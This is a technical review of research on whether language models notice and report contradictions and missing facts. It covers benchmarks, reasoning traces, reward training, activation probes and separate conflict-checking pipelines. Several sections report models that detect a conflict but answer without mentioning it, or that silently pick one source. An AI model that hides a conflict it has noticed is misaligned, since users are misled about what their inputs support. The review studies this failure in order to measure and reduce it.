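Each Qwen3 model can run with reasoning on or off, so both columns come from the same weights. The comparison isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace, which raised unprompted reporting by 6 to 11 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are separate models built on the same base, and only R1 is a reasoning model. R1 reported less than half as many flaws as V3. These results fit the explanation that writing a trace increases reporting while reasoning training reduces it. But the evidence about training comes from a single DeepSeek pair, and the two models may differ in other parts of their training.

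Reasoning changed how often models reported flaws unprompted, but when Li and colleagues told them to check, it made almost no difference to how many they found in any of the four pairs. One reason may be that ordinary models also wrote out their working. When told to check with reasoning off, Qwen3 235B used an average of 522 tokens on the easiest problems, about twice as many as for a sound problem.

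Reasoning seems to matter more for some flaws than for others. Models reported direct contradictions most often, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, caught more than 55% of them unprompted. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on the two hardest kinds of flaw, including mistakes in a partial solution. But reasoning did not consistently help more as difficulty increased. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest among the six best models, at 29%.

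### What the final answer leaves out

In PCBench, the share of flaws reported rose most for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 4.0% unprompted to 74.2% when it was told to check. It could evidently find most of the flaws, so its unprompted rate is a poor measure of its ability to detect conflicts.

The scoring covers only the final answer, so it doesn't show which flaws o4-mini noticed but left out of that answer. Response length gives a hint. On the easiest problems, o4-mini used an average of 331 tokens for sound versions and 782 for flawed ones, and o3-mini used nearly four times as many tokens for flawed versions as for sound ones. The flaws clearly lengthened the responses, but awkward numbers could have that effect even if the models never recognised a contradiction.

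Li and colleagues publish a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek-R1 recognised the flaw in a maths problem. In the problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, which is 91 yards, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards. Her grandmother uses half a skein. R1 repeatedly rechecked the figures, wrote that they contradicted each other, and decided to ignore the fraction. Its answer gave a total of 364 yards and described Mariah's share as half a skein, without mentioning the quarter given in the problem.

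Much of the extra reasoning on flawed problems seems to go into trying to make the question answerable rather than finding the flaw. R1 averaged 956 tokens on sound versions of the easiest problems and 2,590 on flawed versions. When told to check for errors, it averaged only 1,014 on the flawed versions. Qwen3 235B followed the same pattern with reasoning on, but o3-mini's responses stayed long even with that instruction.

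The rates for models told to check may somewhat overstate how well they detect errors. The main results do not include how often the same instruction led models to report errors in sound problems, and similar prompts caused many false alarms on requests with several requirements.

### Questions with a missing fact

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that lack a necessary fact. In the simplest, the model must find the value of an expression such as ln(a + b) without being given a or b. Others are school or competition problems with a fact removed, or stories paired with a question from a different story. A missing fact is not a conflict, but the model faces the same choice between pointing out the fault and answering anyway.

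Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much on questions with a missing fact as on sound ones, while ordinary models wrote about the same amount on both. The extra text seldom helped. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct noticed the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it on 44.0% of 582 altered school problems, using 219 tokens on average. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses did so on 24.6%, using 2,302 tokens. R1 itself did so on 16.5%. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.7%, slightly above every ordinary model, so reasoning training does not always lower this rate.

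Fan and colleagues also looked for where each trace first expressed doubt that the problem was solvable. On the school problems, 95.5% of R1's traces contained such doubt, and it first appeared in the second paragraph on average. R1's responses were about 54 paragraphs long, and each used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times, compared with about 4 times in each response to a sound question. R1 seems to have detected the fault early and then spent most of its reasoning guessing what the user meant.

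The 95.5% may overstate how often R1 detected the fault, because a model that routinely checks whether it has enough information would also express doubt about sound questions. Fan and colleagues give no comparable figure for those.

They suggest that the habit comes from rewarding correct answers without limiting their length, and that it spreads when developers train other models on the resulting traces. To test whether it spreads this way, they trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to the formula questions. Its responses became longer, and it declined faulty questions less often. R1 had declined only 6% of the formula questions, so the small model had mostly seen responses that did not decline. The experiment shows that a model can pick up the habit from a few examples, but it does not test whether rewards created it.

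### Why DeepSeek-R1 did well on contradictory requests

DeepSeek-R1 reported 19.6% of the flaws in PCBench unprompted, yet it had the highest F1 score in *ConInstruct*, at 91.5%. The difference probably comes mainly from what the two tests asked for. *ConInstruct* asked whether the requirements conflicted, whereas PCBench usually asked for a number, so reporting a flaw meant adding something unrequested. When *ConInstruct* gave R1 the contradictory requests as ordinary tasks, R1 also did most of them without mentioning the conflict.

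*ConInstruct* did not test DeepSeek-V3, so its result does not prove that reasoning training made R1 better at detection. In PCBench, V3 did as well as R1 when told to check. But part of R1's lead in *ConInstruct* came from raising few false alarms, so reasoning may have improved its judgment in a way that PCBench does not measure. Step-by-step prompts had mixed effects on ordinary models' ability to find contradictions in documents.

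*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* found a much larger advantage for reasoning models. In a typical item, the model reads five rules that lead from X0 to X5, along with statements that X0 is true and X2 is false. It must say whether X5 is true, and the expected answer is "Indeterminate" because the premises contradict each other. The ordinary models scored at or near zero, while the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

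Some of that advantage may come from how the test was set up. The ordinary models were limited to 128 tokens of output, while the reasoning models had limits of at least 6,144. The prompt also did not explain that "Indeterminate" covered contradictions, and "True" is a defensible answer because the rules still lead to X5. In a closer comparison, between two versions of Gemma 4 12B, the reasoning version scored 7.5% and the ordinary one scored zero.

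### The same models before and after training

The most direct way to test the effect of rewards is to train a model and compare it with the same model before training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on 246 problems that people had confirmed to be unanswerable, most of them because of missing or ambiguous information. Every question ended with an invitation to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

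Song and colleagues found that standard reasoning training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. After this training, none of the four models they tested refused more than 2% of the unanswerable problems. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three of the models refused 73–90% of the unanswerable problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 1%.

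The reward explains why a few faulty problems can make such a difference. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability q that a question is unanswerable, and a probability p that its answer would be correct if the question were sound. In the mixed training, a refusal earns an average reward of q and an answer earns (1 − q) × p. Refusing is therefore the better choice when:

q > p / (1 + p)

If a model's confidence in its answer is 90%, assuming the question is sound, it should refuse once its estimated probability that the question is faulty reaches 47%. At 20% confidence, the threshold falls to 17%. Standard training gives no reward for refusing, whatever the level of doubt.

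The low threshold on difficult problems could also encourage needless refusals. With the mixed training, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of American competition problems and by at most 5 on school problems. But the competition set has only 40 problems, and the model whose accuracy fell the most on it hardly ever refused.

"I don't know" does not tell the user what is wrong with the question. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give more useful responses. They gave responses 0 points for silently inventing the missing fact, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for giving a formula with the unknown value left in, and 100 for asking for the missing fact. The table shows average scores on 274 problems.

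| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Also rewards for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Also rewards for asking, giving a formula or declining | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers greatly lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. Forgetting may explain some of the drop, because Tong and colleagues had first fine-tuned both models on their own synthetic data. Llama's score started near zero, so it could hardly fall, and it rose slightly. The extra gain from rewarding questions and formulas is modest and partly reflects the scale, which gives those responses more points than a plain refusal.

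Another test suggests that the training changed what Qwen3-8B reported more than what it could recognise. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, its score fell from 33.5 to 8.8 after training on correct answers alone. But when the prompt invited it to reply "I don't know", it did so correctly on 74.1% of the problems, compared with 72.6% before that training. The models that Song and colleagues trained almost never refused, even with a similar prompt. This difference may be due to the different starting models, the earlier fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, or both.

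Teaching models to report faulty questions slightly lowered their accuracy on sound ones. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school problems was 91.5% after training with Tong and colleagues' full method and 93.9% after training that rewarded only correct answers. About 30% of the training problems lacked a necessary fact. In a shorter experiment, raising that share to 50% increased the score on faulty problems by 9 points but lowered accuracy on school problems from 90.1% to 82.1%.

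These results are about mathematics and mostly about missing facts, so it is unclear how well the training would carry over to contradictory instructions or documents. The training may also not work for every kind of uncertainty. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-14B when to decline factual questions with reinforcement learning and found no consistent gains (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*).

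### More reasoning within one model

If reasoning itself helps, the same model should report more flaws when it reasons for longer. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 120 flawed questions, most of them with images. For example, some had text that contradicted the picture, and others lacked a necessary image.

| Reasoning effort | Flaw noted in trace | Flaw reported in answer |
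|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 41.3% |
| High | 53.7% | 46.7% |

At high effort, the model detected hardly any more flaws than at medium effort, but it reported more of those it detected. The overall rise in reporting amounts to only about nine questions out of 120, so some of it may be chance. Allowing longer responses at high effort brought no steady improvement.

The full benchmark also shows why comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models should include false alarms. On a set of 639 paired questions, Qwen3-VL 235B reported 58.8% of flaws without a reasoning trace, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 39.6% with reasoning on. But Qwen also criticised 18.8% of the sound questions, compared with 1.6% for Claude. Subtracting the false alarm rates leaves 40 points for Qwen and 38 for Claude, so Qwen's apparent lead comes almost entirely from reporting flaws more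 readily, whether or not they exist.

Tong and colleagues also compared reasoning modes, but their result differed from PCBench's. Qwen3 235B scored 12.3 on their scale with reasoning off and 6.8 with it on. These figures may be unreliable, because GPT-5's overall score in the same table is higher than its score on any of the six problem types that make up the total.

Very long reasoning traces do not seem to help. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models flawed requests for recommendations, such as one for a book with print larger than 12 points when the catalogue did not list print sizes. For seven reasoning models, including recent ones, it divided each model's responses into ten groups by trace length. The share of answers that reported the flaw peaked at 62.9% in the seventh group. In the group with the longest traces, only 18.2% of answers reported the flaw, explained it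 correctly and handled it well.

Difficult requests may cause both long traces and poor answers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for model, flaw type and input length, and still found that detection levelled off while answer quality declined. Their 6,000-token limit may also have cut off some of the longest responses.

Comparisons between effort settings can be misleading too, because a higher setting does not always produce much more reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting barely changed the length of two models' reasoning traces on arithmetic problems. The setting seems to act mainly as an upper limit, so it has little effect when a model would have stopped earlier.

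Even a large increase in reasoning may make no difference when a model is explicitly asked to look for errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 200 attempted proofs twice, using about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof the first time and about 10,400 the second. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the reference grades 84% of the time both times. For gpt-oss-120b, however, raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased agreement from 72% to 84%.

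## Signs of conflict inside the model

Reasoning traces can be incomplete, and many models don't produce them. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations might show that a model detected a conflict even when its answer doesn't mention one.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, or vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer reads the vector and adds two results to it:

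new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block then processes each position on its own. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. At the last token of the prompt, the residual stream must contain the information that determines the first token of the answer, so many studies look for signs of conflict there.

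A probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. To build one, researchers run the model on prompts with and without a conflict and save the vector h at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w so that

P(conflict) = σ(w · h)

is high for the prompts with a conflict and low for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Testing the probe on new prompts, one layer at a time, shows where the information appears.

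Most of these studies report AUROC (or AUC), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies a conflict, such as odd wording in an edited document. Steering is a stronger test. Researchers add a direction, often the one the probe found, to the residual stream while the model writes and check whether its behaviour changes.

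A probe's training labels also affect what it detects. A probe trained to distinguish prompts with conflicts from prompts without them detects whether a conflict is present. If the labels instead record which instruction or document the model followed, the probe detects the model's choice, and it could do this perfectly even if the model never represented the other instruction or document.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

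An early study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a conflict can be detected inside a model. The researchers first asked models questions without documents to learn what each had memorised. They then repeated each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the memorised answer, and trained probes to tell the two cases apart before the model wrote anything.

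In Llama 3 8B, the probes were no better than chance in the early layers. The signal appeared around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy at layer 14. Llama 2 7B showed the same trend on three sets of questions. A second probe, which predicted whether the answer would follow the passage or the model's memory, was most accurate slightly later, at layer 16 or 17. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model registers the conflict before it picks a source. The order of the peaks fits that account, but a peak shows where information is easiest for a probe to read, which may not be where the model uses it.

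The main set of questions creates contradictions by swapping names in real passages, so the probe may partly detect names that look out of place. Testing it on altered passages about facts the model never learned would help distinguish this from detecting a conflict with what the model learned.

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, much the same team (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) steered the model's choice of source. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector into many simpler features. Editing a small set of these features in layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3 8B made the model rely more on the passage or more on its memory, depending on the edit. The middle layers therefore influence which source the model relies on. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the signal that a conflict exists.

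*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also probes for the presence of a conflict, using pairs of original and edited facts. On new examples from the same collection, accuracy was 97–98% for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It fell to 80–89% on three other sets of questions, so some of what the probes had learned was specific to the original collection. The probes had three layers, so they could have computed part of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model.

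The same work found a stronger signal in larger models. It measured the distance between activations for agreeing and contradicting statements, on a scale where zero means no difference. The highest value across layers was 0.34 for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.43 at 4 billion, 0.66 at 8 billion and 0.70 at 32 billion.

### Documents that contradict each other

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, probed models for internal signs of disagreement between supplied documents. They compared conflicting and consistent versions of the same material across six types of conflict. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC exceeded 0.85 for most types in the middle and later layers, and gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. The signal appeared early for conflicts involving dates and later for those that required inference or world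 knowledge. Models are also worse at reporting contradictions that require inference.

Two of the six types would not count as conflicts under a strict definition. In one, documents describe different things that share a name. In the other, the documents give compatible answers at different levels of detail, such as a broad diagnosis and a more specific one. The probes may therefore respond to differences between documents in general, not just to conflicts.

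The model did not use this information well. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about conflicts over time, and it tended to favour whichever document came first. When Yang and colleagues gave it several documents, its activations resembled those for the first document alone more than those for the others. Steering the activations towards the average for all the documents raised accuracy on these questions to 38.7%.

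### Choosing a document without telling the user

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) most directly examined cases where a model does not mention a conflict. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open-weight model, a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one case, the first document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985, and the model answered from the second without mentioning the disagreement.

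They averaged the activations from answers that followed document 2, did the same for document 1, and took the difference:

direction = (average for document 2 − average for document 1) / length of that difference

The sign of a new activation's projection onto this direction indicates which document the answer uses. At layer 13, the AUROC on new questions was 0.994. It stayed above 0.99 with the documents in swapped order, so the direction did not merely reflect their position.

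The activations behind this near-perfect score came from the tokens where the model was giving its answer, which makes the score less surprising. Activations from the end of the prompt or the start of the response gave much weaker results. The direction also affected the answer. Without steering, the model followed document 2 in 51.5% of 200 cases. Pushing the activations one way along this direction raised this to 74.7% of the answers that clearly chose a document, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them along a random direction had almost no effect.

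The direction indicates which side the model chose, but not whether there is a conflict. Better evidence of a conflict comes from about 156 neurons that help write this choice into the residual stream. Their signal was stronger when the model saw two contradictory documents than when it saw the same document twice, a document with its paraphrase, or one document alone. The difference remained for questions that the model could not answer from memory.

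Assefa and Cho then measured how often the model disclosed the conflict. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in about 11% of answers. When the prompt told it to report any disagreement between the documents, it did so in 35.3% of 1,500 responses. In 22.4% the model declined to choose between the documents, while in the rest of the responses that disclosed the conflict it still favoured one. They counted another 12% of responses, which were cut off, as failures to disclose, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

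A separate direction predicted whether the model would tell the user about the conflict. It worked best at layer 17, just before the response began, and was much weaker than the direction for the choice of document. It distinguished answers that named the conflict and took no side from plain one-sided answers with an AUROC of about 0.85. For answers that named the conflict but took a side, the AUROC was only 0.615. These results suggest that choosing a source and telling the user about the disagreement depend on at least partly different processes.

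The steering test used 109 cases in which the model had given a one-sided answer despite the instruction to report disagreements. The model could not answer any of these questions from memory. Adding the disclosure direction made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 cases. Also adding a second direction, meant to stop it from settling on one side, raised this to 46 cases, or 42%. In one case, the model had said that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989. With steering, it gave both documents' dates, 1996 and 1989, and explained that the correct date could not be determined from the documents.

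The figure of 46 comes from the best of several settings, so it may be slightly inflated. The test also used only conflicting documents, with no matching set that agreed, so it is unclear whether steering helped the model report conflicts it had detected or just made it more likely to claim a conflict.

The result only partly carried over to Google's Gemma 3 1B. A direction at layer 12 again tracked which document the model chose, with an AUROC of 0.98, but steering along it changed the choice in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction. Disclosure was again easiest to predict at layer 17, before the response began, but Assefa and Cho did not try to steer it in Gemma.

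Both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may handle competing documents differently. Older Qwen models of similar size were barely better than chance at recognising contradictory requests. If the 0.8-billion-parameter model has the same weakness, it may give some of its one-sided answers because it fails to recognise the conflict.

### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

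Studies of system-user conflicts have mostly used probes to identify which side the model takes. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) expanded Geng and colleagues' prompts and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt, the user or neither. The probes' AUC exceeded 0.89, and most of the improvement came in roughly the first ten layers.

Zeng also measured how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first token the model would write. In 25.6% of system-user conflicts, one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it. This is weak evidence that the model detects the conflict, though Zeng calls it conflict detection. Two instructions can have opposite effects on a token without the model representing that they disagree. An attempt to steer the model towards the system prompt seemed to strengthen instruction following regardless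 of the instruction's source.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show how much of a probe's success can come from the prompts themselves. They used 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and probed three models for which rule they chose. For comparison, they trained a second classifier that received only a description of the prompt: the pair of rules, the wording style and which rule was in the system prompt. The accuracies below give equal weight to both outcomes, so guessing scores 50%.

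| Model | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from prompt description | Position of best reading | Answers that mentioned the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 80% | End of prompt | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 75% | End of response | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 77% | Start of response | 0.3% |

Reading the activations gives a gain of 16 to 20 points over using the prompt description alone, which is a fairer measure of the information they add than the distance from chance. For Qwen, the best reading of the activations also came after the model had finished answering, when its choice was already visible in the text.

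Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes showed no general signal for "the system prompt wins". When they trained a probe on one category of rule and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 50% in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

Their steering experiment shows why an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. On four pairs of rules, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable responses. Adding the average of four probe directions, one for each pair, raised this to 53.0%, while the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. Some of the successes were also superficial. For example, one response scored as present tense had switched from the past tense to the future.

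The detector in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a finished response broke the system instruction, so it too provides no direct evidence that the model itself detected a conflict.

### Conflicts in multimodal reasoning traces

A reasoning model may run into a conflict partway through its reasoning. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open-weight models that reason about images and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each model produced about 2,500 reasoning traces on problems that each contained one of three kinds of conflict: between the image and the text, between the image and the model's knowledge, or between the text and the model's knowledge.

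Another model marked the passages in each trace where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts. It found at least one in 78–90% of the traces, depending on which model had produced them. Tang and colleagues then trained probes to detect, at each token, whether a conflict was present and what kind it was. The signal was strongest in the middle to late layers, around layer 20 in the two smaller models and layer 39 in the largest.

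For whole passages, the AUC was between 93.2% and 98.8%. These scores use the highest reading within each marked passage, but a live monitor would not have the passages marked in advance. On single tokens, the published example missed 46.6% of those in conflict passages and flagged 11.3% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of tokens were in conflict passages, only about one flag in five would be correct.

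These probes detect whether a conflict is present, but only if it is one that the other model could find in the written trace. They therefore cannot show that a model notices conflicts that don't appear in its trace. At most, they could help identify cases where a conflict appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

It was easier to steer the models towards the source that the benchmark treats as reliable, such as the image when it contradicted the text, than towards the competing source. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have a built-in preference among sources, and that steering can strengthen this preference more easily than reverse it.

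### Do models notice more than they say?

Probes for the presence of a conflict give the idea some support. In several open-weight models, the activations just before an ordinary answer differ when a document contradicts what the model learned in training or when documents contradict each other, even though the prompt does not ask about conflicts. Tests that ask about conflicts cannot show this, because the question may lead a model to make a comparison it would not otherwise make.

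Probes that predict which instruction a model will follow add much less evidence that it has detected a conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that a model that sometimes follows the system prompt and sometimes the user must carry some information about which one it will follow. That would be true even if it had overlooked one of the instructions.

The existing studies do not establish whether a model's activations signal a conflict when its answer fails to mention it. Those that probe for the presence of a conflict do not report whether the signal is as strong in these answers as in answers that disclose the conflict. Assefa and Cho separate the two kinds of answer, but their main directions track which document the model chooses and how likely it is to disclose the conflict. A more decisive experiment would train a probe to detect the presence of a conflict, apply it to answers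 that don't mention one, and steer along the probe's direction to see whether the model begins to mention real conflicts without inventing others.

For now, the best evidence that models detect more conflicts than they mention is behavioural. The models in *Silent Arbitration*, for example, recognised many more conflicts when asked than they mentioned during ordinary tasks. The probes make it more plausible that models detect some of these conflicts without being asked. The probe results are most convincing for plain factual contradictions in models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run probes on proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, because probing requires access to the activations.

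## Checking for conflicts in a separate step

A model writing an answer often follows one side of a conflict without mentioning the other. Developers can add a separate model call or program that only looks for conflicts. They can run this check before the model answers, or before anyone uses a system prompt or document collection, and send the result to a person who decides what to do.

In self-checks tested by Kariyappa and Suh, a model could detect a conflict between instructions in a separate call, even after following the wrong one. This suggests that Tony Mason overstates the problem in *Arbiter*, where he argues that the model carrying out a set of instructions cannot also detect contradictions in them, because it smooths them over as it works. Asking about conflicts separately therefore seems to matter more than using a different model.

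A separate check can also make false alarms less disruptive, because it can add a warning to the answer instead of stopping the task, as the checking prompt in *ConInstruct* did.

### How the number of comparisons grows

The most thorough check compares every document with every other one. For N documents, Gokul and colleagues give the number of model calls as:

pairs = N(N − 1) / 2

triples = N(N − 1)(N − 2) / 6

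Twenty documents make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. Checking every pair and triple for conflicts, and each document for contradictions within itself, takes 1,350 calls per question.

| Documents | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

False alarms add up too. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, independently of one another, checking every pair among 20 documents that all agree has an 85% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

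Putting all the documents in one call avoids the comparisons, but the results are unreliable. In Gokul and colleagues' test, this approach missed many contradictions. *CLASH*, the 2026 system for policy documents, gave models a whole document and told them to list its contradictions. The models found more than 90% of the planted ones, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were correct.

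*CLASH* compares only the pairs most likely to conflict. One of its collections has 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. Searching for the 25 clauses most similar to each one reduces this to about 31,000 pairs. To improve the search, a model first writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and the system looks for text similar to either. GPT-5 mini then cuts the list to 490 pairs, and GPT-5.1 judges each pair with the five clauses on either side of each clause as context.

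The surrounding text reduced false alarms from 29 to 5, because it often showed that one clause was an exception to the other or applied to different staff. But it also reduced the planted contradictions caught from 81 to 76 out of 100. The false alarm counts are somewhat too low because they leave out many wrong pairings that involved a planted clause.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Even a perfect check of every pair of statements would miss conditional contradictions such as the one about the family's winter holidays. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of statements can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is compatible.

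The proof uses graph colouring, which is like planning shifts. Suppose three people each work either mornings or evenings, and three statements, one for each pair of people, say that the two work different shifts. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because there are only two shifts. With four people and three shifts, there are six such statements, and any five can be true together but all six cannot. Checking every group of three statements would not reveal that conflict either.

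Their alternative first has a model check whether the whole set of statements is consistent. If the model finds a conflict, the procedure repeatedly splits the set to find the smallest group of statements that cannot all be true. When the conflict spans both halves, the procedure keeps one half as context while narrowing down the other. It then removes one of the conflicting statements from the set and has the model check the rest again. The number of calls needed to find a conflict grows roughly with k × log N, where k is the number of statements in the conflict and N is the number in the set. For two conflicting statements among 30, that is on the order of 10 calls, compared with 435 for checking every pair.

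The researchers compared this procedure with a single prompt that asked for the largest consistent set of claims. On claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the valid claims with the single prompt and 95.7% with the procedure. The single prompt usually removed the contradictions but also discarded many claims unrelated to them. But on claims from FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept more valid claims with the single prompt (98.4%) than with the procedure (95.8%).

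Every planted conflict in the VitaminC test is between two claims, so the test does not measure how well the procedure finds conflicts among three or more. The search also starts only if the model recognises that the whole set is inconsistent, and the models in Gokul and colleagues' test often failed at this step.

### Using a small classifier first

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, published in May, compare every pair but use a language model only for the doubtful ones. Their system works as follows:

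1. It retrieves five documents for a question, which make ten pairs.
2. A small program converts each document, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers.
3. A classifier receives both lists, the differences between them and their products. It decides whether the documents conflict and gives its confidence. A second classifier labels the pair as a factual conflict, a conflict over time, a difference of opinion or no conflict.
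4. If the first classifier's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini judges the pair instead.
5. For factual conflicts, the system ranks the documents by qualities such as authority and recency. For conflicts over time it prefers the newest document, and for differences of opinion it keeps all the views.
6. GPT-4o-mini writes the answer and adds notes about any conflicts.

The classifier settled 73% of pairs without the language model. The table shows the results on 5,000 pairs.

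| Detector | Accuracy | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 89.2% | 0.12 seconds | $0 |
| Classifier, with GPT-4o-mini for doubtful pairs | 90.8% | 0.85 seconds | $12.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 95.1% | 2.34 seconds | $34.00 |

The combination costs 62% less than using GPT-4o-mini for every pair, but it is only 1.6 points more accurate than the free classifier. The classifier evidently gives many wrong answers with high confidence, and those pairs never reach GPT-4o-mini. No threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 raised accuracy above 91.3%.

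The combined detector had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 85.6%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the pairs that did not conflict. With ten pairs per question, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of questions whose documents all agree, if its errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

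The full system also improved the answers. On ConflictQA, GPT-4o judged 68.9% of the system's answers correct, compared with 49.2% for ordinary RAG. But a GPT-4o-mini prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and answer in the same call reached 63.1%, so most of the improvement did not require a separate step. Across three test sets, the full system beat that prompt by 5.3 to 6.1 points. Some of this lead arose because GPT-4o favored answers with notes about conflicts. Wang and colleagues removed the notes and estimated the remaining lead at 3.1 to 3.7 points.

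Detecting conflicts contributed little without a method for settling them. On NQ-Conflict, one of the three sets, the full system answered 71.4% of questions correctly. It answered 58.2% correctly with detection but no such method, and 54.8% without detection.

The test data are only partly independent. The classifier was trained on 3,000 pairs from ConflictQA, though the test used different questions. The accuracy figures above come from NQ-Conflict, where GPT-4o inserted the conflicts. In a human check of 100 items, 91% were correct. The most independent test used AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in training. The classifier's F1 there was 83.4%, compared with 88.7% for detection on NQ-Conflict. However, documents that answer different readings of an ambiguous question can all be true, so some of the AmbigQA conflicts would not count under a strict definition.

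### Checking on entry or on retrieval

*ConflictRAG* checks the documents it retrieves for each question, so it may compare the same two documents many times. A system can instead check each document once, when it enters the collection. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from November 2026, tested both approaches with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| | Check on entry | Check on retrieval |
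|---|---|---|
| Passages compared | Each new passage with similar ones from other files, at most 30 | The top five passages for a question, in pairs |
| Response to a conflict | Holds back the new passage until a person decides | Adds a warning to the answer |
| Calls to the judge | 617 in total, for 860 passages | 9.7 per question |
| Precision | 95.1% | 69.2% |
| Recall | 78.7% | 65.3% |

The 860 passages make about 369,000 pairs, but the search for similar text left only 617 to judge. The retrieval check makes 9.7 calls per question, so it would have made more calls than the entry check after about 64 questions. *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which work done when documents are added is worthwhile once people read them often enough. The entry check also takes people's time, since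 it flagged 173 cases for review, seven of them false alarms.

The precision and recall figures do not show that entry is inherently the better time to detect conflicts, because the two checks judged different pairs and used different prompts. The retrieval prompt was meant to be stricter and set four conditions for a conflict, but it made the judge worse at passages with several claims. As the number of claims in a passage rose from one to six, the retrieval judge's recall fell from 86.3% to 52.0%, while the entry judge's stayed near 85%.

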